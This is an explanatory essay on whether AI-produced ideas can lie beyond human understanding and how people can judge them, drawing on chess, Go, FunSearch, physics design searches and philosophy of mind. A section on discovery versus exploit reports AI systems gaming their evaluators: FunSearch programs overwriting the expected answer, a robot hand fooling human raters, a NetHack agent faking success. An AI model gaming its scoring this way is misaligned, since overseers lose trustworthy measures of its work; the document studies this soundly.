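# AI ideas beyond human understanding, and whether people can judge them wrong

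## What it can mean for an idea to be beyond human understanding

Philosophers have long asked whether the human mind can understand everything that is true. The question has become practical because artificial intelligence (AI) systems now help to produce chess moves, scientific hypotheses and mathematical proofs that no person had thought of. An idea here means anything that can be right or wrong, such as a claim, a proof, a plan or a move in a game. If some AI ideas are beyond human understanding, people need grounds for judging them wrong that do not require understanding them. Whether people can have such grounds depends largely on what "beyond" means.

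### Producing, grasping and checking

When people talk about "having" or "getting" an idea, they ordinarily don't distinguish between producing it, grasping it and checking it. Producing an idea means coming up with it. Grasping it means understanding why it is right, well enough to explain it, use it and see where it would fail. Checking it means establishing whether it is correct, which a person can do with or without grasping it.

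A person can produce, understand or check an idea without doing the other two. A student who guesses an exam answer has produced an idea without understanding or checking it. A driver whose mechanic explains that a worn belt squeals in damp weather may understand the explanation well enough to predict which mornings will be noisy, although she did not come up with the diagnosis and has not checked whether the belt is worn. Someone who turns a stranger's key in a lock has checked that the key fits without having cut it or knowing how the pins inside line up.

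Grasping is the hardest of these to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) describes several philosophers who hold that grasping how things fit together gives people abilities that belief alone does not. For example, a mechanic who understands engines can make sense of one she has never seen and predict how a change in one part will affect the others. Strevens (2024), in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, adds that a person may have a correct explanation and still not understand, because she has not yet grasped it. Kareem Khalifa agrees that understanding involves abilities, but argues that they are ordinary rather than special, and that scientists use them whenever they test an explanation.

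People often misjudge how well they understand something. The psychologist Frank Keil, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports, found that we often wrongly believe we understand how a helicopter gets its lift or how pedals drive a bicycle. The feeling that an idea makes sense is therefore weak evidence of understanding it, which is why the definition above requires performances that other people can test. Understanding is also harder to pass on than a fact. A clerk can let someone know that a train arrives at 4:15 by saying so, but a teacher who explains diabetes may leave her students able to repeat her sentences without understanding the disease. Some philosophers think understanding can be passed on nearly as easily as knowledge once the listener has the right background concepts. On that view, a failure to understand may show only that the listener lacks those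 concepts.

### Four grades of "beyond"

Chess can illustrate all four grades, because its rules settle which moves are right whether or not anyone knows why.

Grade one covers ideas that nobody had thought of but that anyone with training can follow once told. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, give an example from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. In one position, most players would capture a pawn or piece with the rook and continue the attack near the enemy king. AlphaZero instead moves its queen to the back row to regroup on the other side of the board, which is the only plan that keeps the advantage. A strong player who is told the plan can see its point.

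*The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) looks for ideas of this sort in research and calls them "cognitively unavailable". These are directions that fit what a field already knows but that nobody in the field is well placed to propose, because no group of researchers happens to combine the necessary concepts and methods. Such an idea may look obvious in hindsight. The paper measures availability against one community, the researchers who wrote 16,068 papers on AI language models, so an idea that is out of reach for them could be commonplace in another community.

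Grade two covers ideas too long or intricate for a person to go through. Chess programmers have worked out complete tables of perfect play for positions with few pieces by starting from every checkmate and reasoning backwards. ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022) reports that the longest forced mate takes 115 moves with five pieces, 262 with six and 549 with seven. Anyone could play through those 549 moves in an afternoon. But the win is forced only if the winning side can answer every alternative defence, and these branch into too many lines for a person to go through, even though each line follows from rules a child can learn.

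Mathematics has a purer case, a proof that is too long for anyone to read. Three whole numbers form a Pythagorean triple when the squares of the two smaller ones add up to the square of the largest, as with 3, 4 and 5. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, proved that it is impossible to colour every whole number red or blue without making some triple all one colour. The computation took about two days on 800 processor cores, and the proof fills almost 200 terabytes. As *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) recounts, the colouring is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for the numbers up to 7,825. A second team ran a reconstructed version of the proof through a checking program that had itself been proved correct. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016)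 describes that run, which divided the problem into a million cases and took 2,608 days of computing time to confirm them. A person still has to examine the translation of the colouring question into logical formulas, but that translation is short.

An idea belongs to grade three when people have established that it is correct but do not know why. In 1977 Kenneth Thompson of Bell Laboratories brought to a conference in Toronto a table of perfect play for king and queen against king and rook, covering about four million positions. The side with the queen nearly always has a theoretical win, and masters can ordinarily force it against a human opponent. Two international masters repeatedly failed to do so against the table's defence. Van Emden and Vellino's *From Chinese Room to Human Window* quotes the AI pioneer Donald Michie, who relates that the masters then wanted to know the key ideas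 behind the defence. There were none, because the table only paired each position with a best move and contained nothing resembling a goal or a theme.

The masters wanted something short that would carry over to positions they had not yet met, so their difficulty was more than the length of the full tree of variations. The tree would show that a move is best because every alternative loses sooner, but it would show this only case by case. People have to find out for each problem whether something short exists. It seems to exist for queen against rook. Van Emden and Vellino describe programs that split the ending into stages, each with a goal that a chess expert can state, and that run quickly on a cheap laptop. Michie used the term "human window" for the region where a person can both understand a method and carry it out. An unexplained result can move into the window when somebody finds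 the right concepts, but there is no guarantee that every result will.

At grade four, no human concept could express the idea. Suppose a chess program won games by sorting positions according to some feature, and every attempt to describe that feature in terms a player could learn, such as king safety or open lines, failed. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) describes what evidence for such a case would look like in a language model. Researchers would find a pattern of internal activity, locate it again across many inputs, and see the model's behaviour change in a regular way when they altered it, but still be unable to say in human terms what the pattern stood for. The paper treats the existence of such patterns in trained systems as an open empirical question. Even a confirmed case would not quite reach grade four, since the lack of a concept today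 does not show that nobody could ever form one. Philosophers call the stronger condition cognitive closure, meaning that a mind's make-up prevents it from forming the concepts that some truth requires.

Chess has so far produced no clear example of an idea beyond human understanding. Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero for concepts absent from human games, and four leading grandmasters got better at solving positions based on those concepts. But the researchers had already discarded any concept they could not teach to a second AI system, so the discarded concepts remain unexplored.

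Arguments about machine ideas often treat evidence for one grade of incomprehensibility as evidence for another. The length of a 200-terabyte proof is evidence that people lack the time and memory to follow it, but not that they are unable to grasp its concepts.

### Two ways to judge wrongly

A person judging an idea can accept a wrong one (false acceptance) or reject a right one (false rejection). Van Emden and Vellino retell a case from the 1970s that contains both errors. The Hoogovens steel company put a rolling mill under computer control and kept its operators as supervisors who could override the computer. The operators could not understand what the line was doing. At first they were tempted to intervene when the system was running with the superior accuracy its designers intended. After they learned not to, they failed to intervene when intervention was needed.

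Whether a person understands an idea is a separate question from whether the idea is wrong. One person may understand an idea that her colleague does not, and a month of study may change that, but no amount of study will change whether the idea is wrong. People understood Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy extremely well, and it was wrong. The masters in Toronto did not understand the table's moves, which were right, though van Emden and Vellino note that some of them may look like mistakes to a master.

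Treating ideas we cannot understand as wrong can mean rejecting good ones. Suppose a system makes a hundred proposals that nobody can follow, and thirty of them are right. If a panel rejects whatever it cannot follow, it makes thirty false rejections and no false acceptances. If it trusts the system instead, it makes seventy false acceptances. It can also suspend judgement, which avoids both errors but gives up the use of thirty good ideas. To do better, the panel needs a way to tell the right proposals from the wrong ones without understanding them.

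### Opaque processes

The Hoogovens operators could see the settings the computer chose but not how it arrived at them. The philosopher Paul Humphreys introduced the term epistemic opacity for this in a 2004 discussion of computer simulations. He wrote that a simulation is opaque because most of its steps "are not open to direct inspection and verification" (quoted in Doboszewski and Elder, 2026, *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*). *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) gives a stricter definition. A process is opaque to a person at a given time if she does not then know every element of it that bears on whether its result is justified. It is essentially opaque to her if, given the kind of creature she is, she could not know them all. Humphreys thought that most computational science is essentially opaque, so people must understand and evaluate methods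 that go beyond their own abilities. He called this the anthropocentric predicament.

Opacity is relative to an agent, as *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) stresses, and it belongs to a process, whereas the four grades belong to ideas. The two can come apart. AlphaZero's calculations are opaque to everyone, yet the queen move they yielded is easy to follow. Thompson's table came from a method that a programmer can explain in a few minutes, and the defence it contains baffled two masters. (The run of that method, position by position, was still more than anyone could follow; a person may know how an algorithm works and have no hope of tracing what it did.)

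Researchers disagree about how much opacity should worry us. Julian Newman argued that opacity is the wrong place to start, since good engineering practice can keep software open to inspection. *Grounds for trust* (2019) replies that engineering practice itself produces opacity, and that a user may trust a process she cannot see into if it is reliable. Doboszewski and Elder accept the point about reliability, but add a condition. Scientists trusted microscopes without a full theory of them, but Doboszewski and Elder think an opaque method earns that trust only where other methods provide independent checks on its results. This condition is hard to meet when a machine works on problems that no other method can address.

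### The systems in question

Most of the recent debate concerns language models, which are AI systems that developers train to predict text. During training, the model receives a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next word or word-fragment, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers whenever the prediction is poor. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. These numbers run into the billions and nobody wrote them by hand, so language models are opaque in a further way. Humphreys called this representational opacity, and *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) explains that the term means no one can tell how the network represents its subject matter.

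Much of the further training is reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that score well more likely. The score comes from an evaluator, which may be a program, an experiment or a person. AlphaZero learned chess this way, scored by the results of games against itself. Its score did not depend on whether people could follow its moves. Unless a designer makes the evaluator reward intelligibility, training does not favour ideas that people can understand.

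Researchers compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an agreed way of marking them. Benchmarks become less useful as systems improve. *Humanity's Last Exam* consists of 2,500 questions at the frontier of expert knowledge. *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026) reports that leading models often scored below 10 per cent on it in early 2025, and that some exceeded 40 per cent by mid-2026. Because an exam of this kind needs an answer key, it measures progress only on questions that people have already answered.

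### Three separate questions

The topic divides into three questions, and answering one does not settle the others. The first is whether ideas beyond human understanding exist, and of which grade. The Pythagorean proof and the Toronto table already provide an answer for grades two and three, but grade four remains in dispute. The second is whether machines can reach such ideas. They might not, even if the ideas exist, since machines also have finite resources and language models learn mostly from what people have written. The third is whether people can judge the ideas a machine produces. People can sometimes test an idea without understanding it, as they can try a key without understanding the lock, but for many ideas it is far from clear what the test would be.

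## How machines arrive at ideas that people had not had

Most of the machine-made ideas that have surprised experts came from the same cycle. A generator proposes candidates and an evaluator scores them. The system then keeps the best candidates, or adjusts the generator to make similar proposals more likely, and starts again. Someone who knows no aerodynamics could improve a paper aeroplane this way. She could fold twenty planes at random, throw them, keep the three that fly farthest, fold twenty variations on those, and repeat the process until the distances stop improving. She might end up with a shape she would never have drawn and could not explain.

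A machine can find ideas that people had missed by repeatedly generating candidates, testing them and varying the best ones. A person could design paper planes the same way, because she can measure how far a plane flies without knowing why it flew well. But the results depend on how the candidates are evaluated. If a fan is running during her tests, she will end up with planes that fly well in front of a fan and may not fly well in still air.

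### Self-play in Go

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. Google's AI laboratory DeepMind built a program called AlphaGo to play it, using two neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on numbers that training adjusts. The policy network proposes moves, and the value network estimates who will win from a given position. The developers first trained the networks to imitate expert players, using 30 million moves from their games, until AlphaGo could predict the human move 57 per cent of the time, according to Google's *AlphaGo*.

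The developers had AlphaGo play thousands of games against itself to get beyond imitation. David Silver, who worked on the program, explains in IT Brew's *where does alphago go now* (2025) that training makes the kinds of moves in a game more likely after a win and less likely after a loss. A single result is a crude score because it covers a couple of hundred moves, both good and bad. But over many games, good moves turn up more often on the winning side, so training makes them more likely overall.

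AlphaGo also searched ahead during a match. According to Demis Hassabis (2026) in *From games to biology and beyond*, the program considered only the most promising lines of play and chose the move most likely to lead to a win.

A later version, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play and was trained without human games. Silver describes its training in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' stories about unexpected machine behaviour. Over forty days, AlphaGo Zero arrived at the standard corner openings that people had refined over many centuries. It then replaced some of them with previously unknown variations that professionals now study. Since it had no human games to copy or recombine, the new openings must have come from the cycle itself.

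### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles. At move 37 of the second game it played a "shoulder hit", a stone placed diagonally next to an opposing stone to press it towards the edge. Go players learn to play this move on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo played it on the fifth, which seems to give the opponent too much territory along the edge.

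Hassabis writes that professional commentators first took the move for a mistake. According to Google Arts & Culture, one of them said he thought it was an original move while double-checking his screens for an error. Silver recalls that some players suspected the person placing AlphaGo's stones had put one in the wrong spot. At DeepMind's London office, Marc Lanctot saw the colleague narrating the game pause in surprise, then try to work out a reason for the move. For the next hour or two, the people in the room were unsure where the game was going.

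Michael Redmond, the professional who gave the English commentary, told the American Go E-Journal on the rest day before the third game that the move had surprised him. He said a programmer who looked through AlphaGo's files had found that the move's probability was about one in ten thousand. Google gives the same figure as the chance that a human would play it. Redmond said the move was at the edge of AlphaGo's search until the analysis of possible continuations made it the first choice. So the part of AlphaGo that had learned from people gave the move a very low probability, but AlphaGo played it because another part estimated that it offered a better chance of winning. A program that only imitated experts would almost certainly have played something else.

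Most moves that experts never play are bad, so a low probability does not show that a move is good. People also play improbable moves. Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which he won, had the same probability of one in ten thousand.

Opinion of move 37 changed quickly, and later accounts have simplified the story. Hassabis calls the move decisive because about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* disputes that it won the game. Expert commentators thought Lee was ahead for several stretches afterwards, and he ran short of time near the end. Redmond also thought that Lee had a good chance until the middle game. AlphaGo's estimate of its own chances was higher than the human estimates, but *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* suggests that only AlphaGo could have checked the human opinions at the time.

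Better evidence came from other programs. In AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), the program KataGo analysed the game and would have played the same shoulder hit after first making one exchange of moves. But KataGo, like AlphaGo, learned by self-play, so the two might share some errors, and people have since found positions that KataGo badly misjudges. Human players have also adopted the idea. Silver says the move is now part of Go knowledge, and Dharna and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Shin and others which found that the creative moves of superhuman programs had improved people's play.

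Move 37 belongs to grade one, but people came close to falsely rejecting it. The commentators' first verdict did no harm because they had no power over the game. If AlphaGo had been advising professionals who could veto its suggestions, they might well have vetoed this move.

### Searching for programs

The same cycle works on mathematics when a computer can score the candidates. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, worked on the cap set problem, which is to find the largest number of points one can choose from a many-dimensional grid without any three lying on a line. The card game Set contains a version of this problem. At most 20 of its 81 cards can lie on the table without three of them forming a set. The problem gets much harder as the number of dimensions grows.

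FunSearch looked for the points indirectly, by having a language model write a short program that gives every point a priority. It then used those priorities to build a collection of points. The evaluator checked that no three were in line and counted the points. FunSearch gave the programs that led to the largest collections back to the language model as material for the next round of changes. The model stayed the same throughout, so the improvements accumulated in the programs.

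Alex Novikov, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that the language models of the time were very simple and had no advanced knowledge of the problem. He attributes the results to repeated small improvements in the code. The code was also readable, and the researchers noticed that one successful program treated coordinates the same way if their positions had the same remainder after division by four. The construction therefore had a symmetry that nobody had asked for. The researchers restricted the search to constructions with that symmetry and soon found much larger ones. The result was the biggest improvement in twenty years to the known lower bound for the problem. The program was in grade three at first, because it was correct but nobody knew why, and it moved to grade one after a few people read it carefully.

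AlphaEvolve, a later DeepMind system, searches for more efficient algorithms in a similar way. Hassabis reports that it found a new way to multiply matrices, the tables of numbers that neural networks use in their calculations. Anyone with enough patience can check such a method by multiplying out its formulas, but it is harder to see why the method needs so few steps, so it probably starts in grade three.

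### Training on problems with known answers

FunSearch kept good programs without changing the language model, but developers can also use the cycle to train the model itself. They give it a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a calculation or code that has to pass tests, and have it write, say, sixteen solutions. If three are right, training makes the choices in those three more likely and the choices in the other thirteen less likely. After training on a great many problems, the model uses methods that nobody demonstrated to it, because they tended to produce right answers.

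A checker that looks only at the final answer will accept a correct answer reached by bad reasoning. DeepMind's AlphaProof avoided this problem by writing formal proofs, in which a program can check every step. Hassabis describes it as the most direct descendant of AlphaGo, because it combined language models with the same kind of reinforcement learning and search. Together with a geometry program, it reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Language models have since produced much more advanced work, including the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs of 2026. Most of what they write is in ordinary mathematical language and belongs to grade one, or to grade two when it is too long to read through.

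With this kind of training, the model learns nothing when all sixteen attempts fail, because none of them is better than the others. Researchers met the same difficulty with NetHack, a computer game in which the player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon. Programs win so rarely that they can't learn from wins alone, so researchers commonly reward the game's running score instead. Partial credit of this kind makes hard problems learnable, but it also changes what the system learns to do. In a 2021 competition, many of the high-scoring programs stayed on the early levels and killed monsters over and over.

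### Designs that worked before anyone knew why

The physicist Mario Krenn has had the same experience as the Go commentators several times, with experiments instead of moves. In March 2014 he set a program to design experiments with entangled photons, particles of light whose properties are linked. The program combined lasers, crystals and other parts at random in simulation and calculated the result. It reported any arrangement that produced the kind of entanglement Krenn wanted, and added useful arrangements to its stock of parts.

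Krenn had allowed the program two crystals, each of which could make a pair of photons that matched in one of three ways. (He compares these to both photons being red, green or blue.) He assumed that the limit was three times three, or nine, dimensions of entanglement. A week later the program had found ten. Krenn needed a few days of discussion with his supervisor, Anton Zeilinger, to see how. The arrangement left open which crystal the photons had come from, and this uncertainty added a possibility. The physicist Leonard Mandel had used a similar technique in the early 1990s, but Krenn had not known of it, and nobody had connected it with this kind of entanglement. Once the group understood the idea, they could extend it to other cases by hand, so it belongs to grade one.

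It happened again with software that Krenn's group began developing in 2021. Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* describes how his student Soren Arlt used it to look for the best way to entangle two particles that have never interacted. Zeilinger and his colleagues had designed an experiment for this in 1993, and the software's design looked nothing like it. "I was convinced that it must be wrong," Krenn said. A separate mathematical analysis showed that the design would work, and in December 2024 a team at Nanjing University built it and confirmed that it did. It used an idea from another branch of optics and was simpler than Zeilinger's. This is also a grade one case, but the idea came closer to being lost than move 37 did, because Krenn could have thrown the design away.

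Gravitational-wave detectors register ripples in space-time by comparing laser beams that have travelled along arms several kilometres long. Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023), in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, began with a general template, a grid of mirrors and beam splitters with up to 463 adjustable numbers. A mirror set to let all the light through has no effect, so different settings turn the template into different instruments. Their program, Urania, ran a thousand searches at once. Each took a design from a common pool and adjusted it in small steps to improve its simulated sensitivity. Better versions replaced their predecessors, and another routine removed parts that made no difference.

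After about 1.5 million processor-hours, Urania had found 50 designs that beat Voyager, a planned upgrade of the American LIGO detectors. The researchers had first tuned Voyager as well as they could for each range of frequencies, so the improvement had to come from a new layout. The best designs were up to 5.3 times as sensitive.

Rana Adhikari, who had led the team that optimised LIGO, told Quanta Magazine that he would have called one of the designs ridiculous if his students had brought it to him. Understanding it took months. The design sent the light around an extra three-kilometre ring before it reached the detector, and probably used principles for reducing quantum noise that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had tried. The 2023 paper explains three of the designs in detail. Nanowerk (2025) reports that many of the tricks in the rest were still "completely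 alien" to the researchers. The explained designs are therefore in grade one, and the others are in grade three for now. Even this grading assumes the simulator is right, because the sensitivity figures come from its calculations.

### Discovery or exploit

Krenn's ten-dimensional state looked impossible but was real. In 2002, by contrast, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell got a circuit that only appeared to work. They used a search modelled on evolution to design an electronic oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady rhythmic signal, and deliberately left out the capacitors that normally set the rhythm. The search found a circuit with a nearly perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed its frequency jumping about. The circuit was a radio whose wiring acted as an aerial and picked up signals from computers in the laboratory. The evaluator measured for only two thousandths of a second, and those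 signals looked steady enough over that time.

Both results scored highly, and by the usual rules both should have been impossible, so neither fact could show that the photon result should be accepted and the circuit rejected. People told them apart by checking outside the search. They examined the circuit with an oscilloscope, which had played no part in the scoring, and Krenn could trace his result back to a known experiment. The circuit belongs to grade one once someone explains that it is a radio.

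A single search can give both kinds of result. When Krenn and colleagues simulated Urania's designs at fewer than a hundred frequencies, the search found detectors that were extremely sensitive at exactly those frequencies. Their score also left out some of the heat-related noise in the mirrors, and the simplified versions of the designs had far too much of it. The researchers had to raise the minimum distance between mirrors from ten centimetres to five metres and rerun the optimisation. FunSearch also produced programs that exploited flaws in the scoring. Some returned the wrong type of number, which the scoring code mishandled, and one located the correct answer in the computer's memory and replaced it with something easier to match. These exploits are all in grade one, because once the researchers had found them, they could say exactly what had gone wrong.

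The problem remains when people do the evaluating. In a 2017 experiment, people watched short video clips of a simulated robot hand and chose the ones in which it seemed closer to grasping an object. Training therefore rewarded any movement that people mistook for progress toward a grasp, and the hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

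Exploits do not go away as the search gets stronger. In another NetHack experiment, the task was to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down. A new method succeeded 40 per cent of the time, far more often than any earlier method. When the researchers watched the games, they saw the program stay on the first level and eat a poisonous mould that makes the player hallucinate. Hallucination changes how the monsters look, and eventually one of them looked like the Oracle, which the scoring code counted as success. Earlier programs had never found this trick. The researchers suspected that theirs did because it explored the game more thoroughly. If so, better systems should make more discoveries but also find more faults in their evaluators.

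Some results fall in between. DeepMind trained a program to control the magnetic coils that hold the hot plasma in place inside an experimental fusion reactor in Lausanne. The program kept the plasma stable, which some of the physicists had not thought possible, but it used coils meant for another purpose and put a heavy strain on the machine. The physicists agreed that it was a new control strategy and asked the team never to use it again. This is another grade-one idea, because they understood it well enough to reject it. They were right to reject it even though it did everything the score required, because they knew that the reactor had to survive, and nobody had thought to include that in the score.

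Krenn and colleagues say that their approach should work wherever a problem has a huge space of possibilities, a reliable and reasonably fast simulator, and a well-defined objective. Many of the ideas people care about most have no such objective. Hassabis says that AlphaGo found a new strategy for Go, but that true invention would mean creating a game as deep and elegant as Go. Only people can currently judge depth and elegance, and a search optimized for human approval may end up like the robot hand.

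## Whether there are ideas no human could ever grasp

Experts soon understood the shoulder hit in Seoul and the ten-dimensional photon state, and nobody has reason to think that humans lack the concepts to understand Urania's unexplained detector designs. Long before machines produced anything surprising, philosophers and scientists were arguing about grade-four ideas, which no human concept could express. They usually began by considering other animals.

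### Rats, chimpanzees and people

The linguist Noam Chomsky divides open questions into problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, and mysteries, which they are not. *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding* (Chomsky, 2014) bases this division on biology. The genes that let a human embryo grow arms and legs also stop it from growing wings. Without such constraints, the embryo would become a shapeless creature moulded by accidents of its surroundings, not a more capable one. Chomsky thinks minds work the same way, so the built-in structure that lets people form some theories must also exclude others. Rats cannot learn to run a maze based on the prime numbers, however much training they get, because they have no concept of a prime. He considers it a "truism" that people have limits of this kind too, and adds that a question is a mystery only relative to a particular organism.

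It is hard to deny that an evolved mind has some limits, but this doesn't settle whether any truth lies beyond them. Chomsky's other example is the navigation of ants and bees, which people cannot match unaided. But biologists can study and explain it, and Chomsky notes that instruments can sometimes duplicate it. So a creature may lack an ability and still understand it. The rats are a better example for his purpose, although unlike people, they have no language or notation with which to build new concepts.

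The philosopher Colin McGinn gave cognitive closure its usual definition in *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989). A type of mind is closed to a property or theory if none of its ways of forming concepts could ever lead it to grasp that property or understand that theory. McGinn imagines a mind that can only form ideas by copying what it perceives. It could watch ice melt and wonder why, but it could never form the concept of an atom. The physical world would always puzzle it, although nothing about melting ice is miraculous. McGinn concludes that a mind's inability to grasp something is not evidence that the thing is unreal, and that a mind may be able to ask a question without being able to understand the answer.

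McGinn thinks people cannot grasp how the brain produces consciousness. In his view, some natural property of the brain must explain it, but looking inward reveals only experiences, not how they depend on the brain. He also argues that a full theory of how brains produce experience would have to cover bats, and that nobody could understand that part without knowing what echolocation feels like to a bat. He admits that the long failure to solve the problem only suggests that it is beyond us. His own example of John Locke is a reason for caution, because Locke believed that the true science of matter was forever beyond us, and McGinn concedes that Locke now seems to have been wrong.

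Martin Rees, then Britain's Astronomer Royal, made the best-known comparison. A 2010 news agency report carried by Brahmand quotes him as saying that "a chimpanzee can't understand quantum theory" and that aspects of reality may likewise be beyond our brains. Rees (2010, *In the beginning*) expected people to reach the limits of their understanding first with very complex systems, above all their own brains, and only later with the nature of space and time.

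A few years later, Rees (2014) added a different argument in *We'll Never Hit Barriers To Scientific Understanding*, whose title is the belief he wants scientists to give up. He points out that people can compute things they cannot grasp. Anyone who has learned some geometry can picture a circle from its equation, but nobody could picture the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly intricate shape, from the short rule that generates it, although a computer draws it easily. Similarly, a computer that solved the equations of quantum physics for every atom in a breaking wave would not give scientists the explanation they want of why waves break.

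The wave and the Mandelbrot set are evidence for unexplained results (grade three) but not for grade four, because people have concepts that help with both, such as turbulence. Only the chimpanzee example supports grade four, and only by analogy. It shows that a mind can have limits it knows nothing about. But it gives no reason to think that people are to some cleverer being what chimpanzees are to people, because the difference between chimpanzees and people might be a step that a species takes only once.

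### From closure to superintelligence

Torres (2014), in *Transhumanism and Philosophy*, distinguishes a mind that can ask a question but not answer it from one that cannot even ask. A dog cannot even ask about palindromes, and does not know that it is missing anything. Torres reasons that this limit depends on the type of mind, since it differs between dogs and people. An artificial mind of another type might therefore have concepts we could never grasp.

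Torres also distinguishes two kinds of superintelligence. A weak one would have the same kinds of thoughts as people but far more speed and memory, so it could combine everything humanity has recorded. It could produce any number of grade-one and grade-two ideas, since each step would use concepts people already have. A strong one would have new kinds of thoughts, and only it would produce grade-four ideas.

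This reasoning shows that a machine might grasp ideas no human could, but it gives no reason to expect that one will. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that every finite thinking system has a built-in structure that limits what it can think. If he was right, machines have limits too, and a machine might be unable to grasp things people find obvious without being able to grasp anything people can't. Language models also learn from what people have written, so most of their concepts are probably human ones. AlphaGo Zero is a better candidate for a different type of mind because it learned without human games, but Go professionals now study its openings.

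### People as universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, argues in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019) that people can think anything an artificial mind can think. He starts from the premise that all thinking is computation. A universal computer can imitate any other computer if it has enough time and memory. The human brain is universal in this sense, since a person can follow any program step by step with pencil and paper. So a brain can carry out any computation that an artificial mind can, apart from limits of speed and memory, which technology can remove.

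In *David Deutsch*, an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Deutsch anticipates the objection that some concepts might need special equipment that people lack. He says such equipment could only be another computer, connected to the rest of the brain by electrical and chemical signals. An artificial device that sent the same signals would do the same job, so people could add the missing part.

In the online discussion *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, commenters object that real brains and computers have finite memory. Another commenter replies that people can make more memory whenever they need it. That is a fair answer about what people could do in principle, but it is less helpful to someone who has to judge a proposal this year. A person who completed one step every second without sleeping would need about 31,700 years for a trillion steps, while a fast modern chip can do that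 many in a second. Deutsch's argument therefore doesn't apply to grade two, and he would presumably agree.

A more serious difficulty is that people can run a program without understanding what it does. The philosopher John Searle imagined a man in a room who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. One of the commenters says that as a small child he could have learned every operation needed for semiconductor physics, one at a time, without knowing why he was doing them or how they were connected. If he had forgotten a step, he could not have worked it out again. Universality therefore guarantees that people can imitate another thinker's computations, but not that they will grasp the ideas. The two masters in Toronto could have looked up every move in Thompson's table and still not have known why the defence worked.

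Besides his argument from computation, Deutsch holds that people are universal explainers, meaning that they can understand anything that anyone can explain. In a passage from his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, quoted in the online discussion, he replies to Rees that if the supposed limit is one of speed or memory, computers can overcome it. He argues that asserting a deeper limit amounts to saying that part of the world cannot be explained, which he compares to an appeal to the supernatural.

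McGinn's definition is a good answer to the charge of supernaturalism because it allows something to be explicable to one kind of mind and not to another. Monkeys cannot understand electrons, but nobody thinks that makes electrons supernatural. Chomsky, who discusses Deutsch's book, adds that progress can be endless and still have limits. English, for example, has infinitely many sentences but doesn't include any Greek ones. Similarly, people could keep finding better explanations forever and never reach some of the true ones.

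Deutsch has a stronger argument, which he made to Patel, that anyone who thinks something is impossible should be able to explain why. Mathematicians did this when they proved that some statements are undecidable, meaning that no method can settle them. Saying that an unsolved problem may be beyond us explains nothing about it, because anyone can say the same of any unsolved problem. This is a good objection to declaring a particular question beyond us, but it doesn't show that no question is.

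Patel also asked whether adults at the lowest level of literacy could learn quantum computing. Surveys put more than a fifth of American adults at that level, where they may be unable to add up a bank deposit slip. Deutsch replied that, apart from cases of brain damage, the obstacle is knowledge and culture. He gave the example of a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but never will, because he doesn't want it enough to do the work, though nothing in his brain prevents it. Patel answered that the intelligence scores of identical twins raised in different families correlate at about 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect match. Deutsch thought some unmeasured feature of the twins' upbringing might explain this.

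Patel's argument about twins is stronger than Deutsch's, since Deutsch has to suppose a cause that nobody has identified. But the evidence from twins does not settle whether some ideas are closed to humans. Test scores measure how well people do at familiar kinds of problem, and a low score may mean that someone needs ten years to learn what another person learns in one. That would matter a great deal to someone who had only a few days to judge a machine's idea, but she could still understand it given enough time.

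One commenter allows that a person with enough added hardware could come to understand anything, but he doubts that this future self could come back and explain it to his present self. If "people" includes beings with greatly extended brains, Deutsch's claim becomes easier to believe but less informative about the people who have to judge machines today.

### Pictures, tools and colleagues

In *The end of science?*, Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) think that the pessimists have confused two kinds of failure. People might be unable to form a correct theory of some part of the world (representational closure), or they might have a correct theory but be unable to get an intuitive feel for it (imaginative closure). Only representational closure would produce ideas of grade four.

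A tesseract is to a cube what a cube is to a square. Nobody can picture one, but its edges are easy to count. Dragging a square in a new direction makes a cube, and dragging a cube in a fourth direction makes a tesseract. The cube has 12 edges in its starting position and 12 in its final position, and each of its 8 corners traces out another edge as it moves, which makes 32 edges in total. Someone who follows this can explain the answer, apply the method to five dimensions and notice a mistake in the reasoning, so they have grasped the idea even though they can't picture it.

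Boudry and colleagues accuse McGinn of concluding, from the confusion people feel about consciousness, that they can never have the correct theory of it. But physicists felt confused by quantum mechanics and had a correct theory anyway. Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* treats quantum mechanics as evidence for the other side, because physicists accept it for its predictions and not because it makes sense to them. Boudry and colleagues reply that the theory comes to make sense with practice. Beginners have to trust the calculation, but experts often feel that a result is wrong before they can say why.

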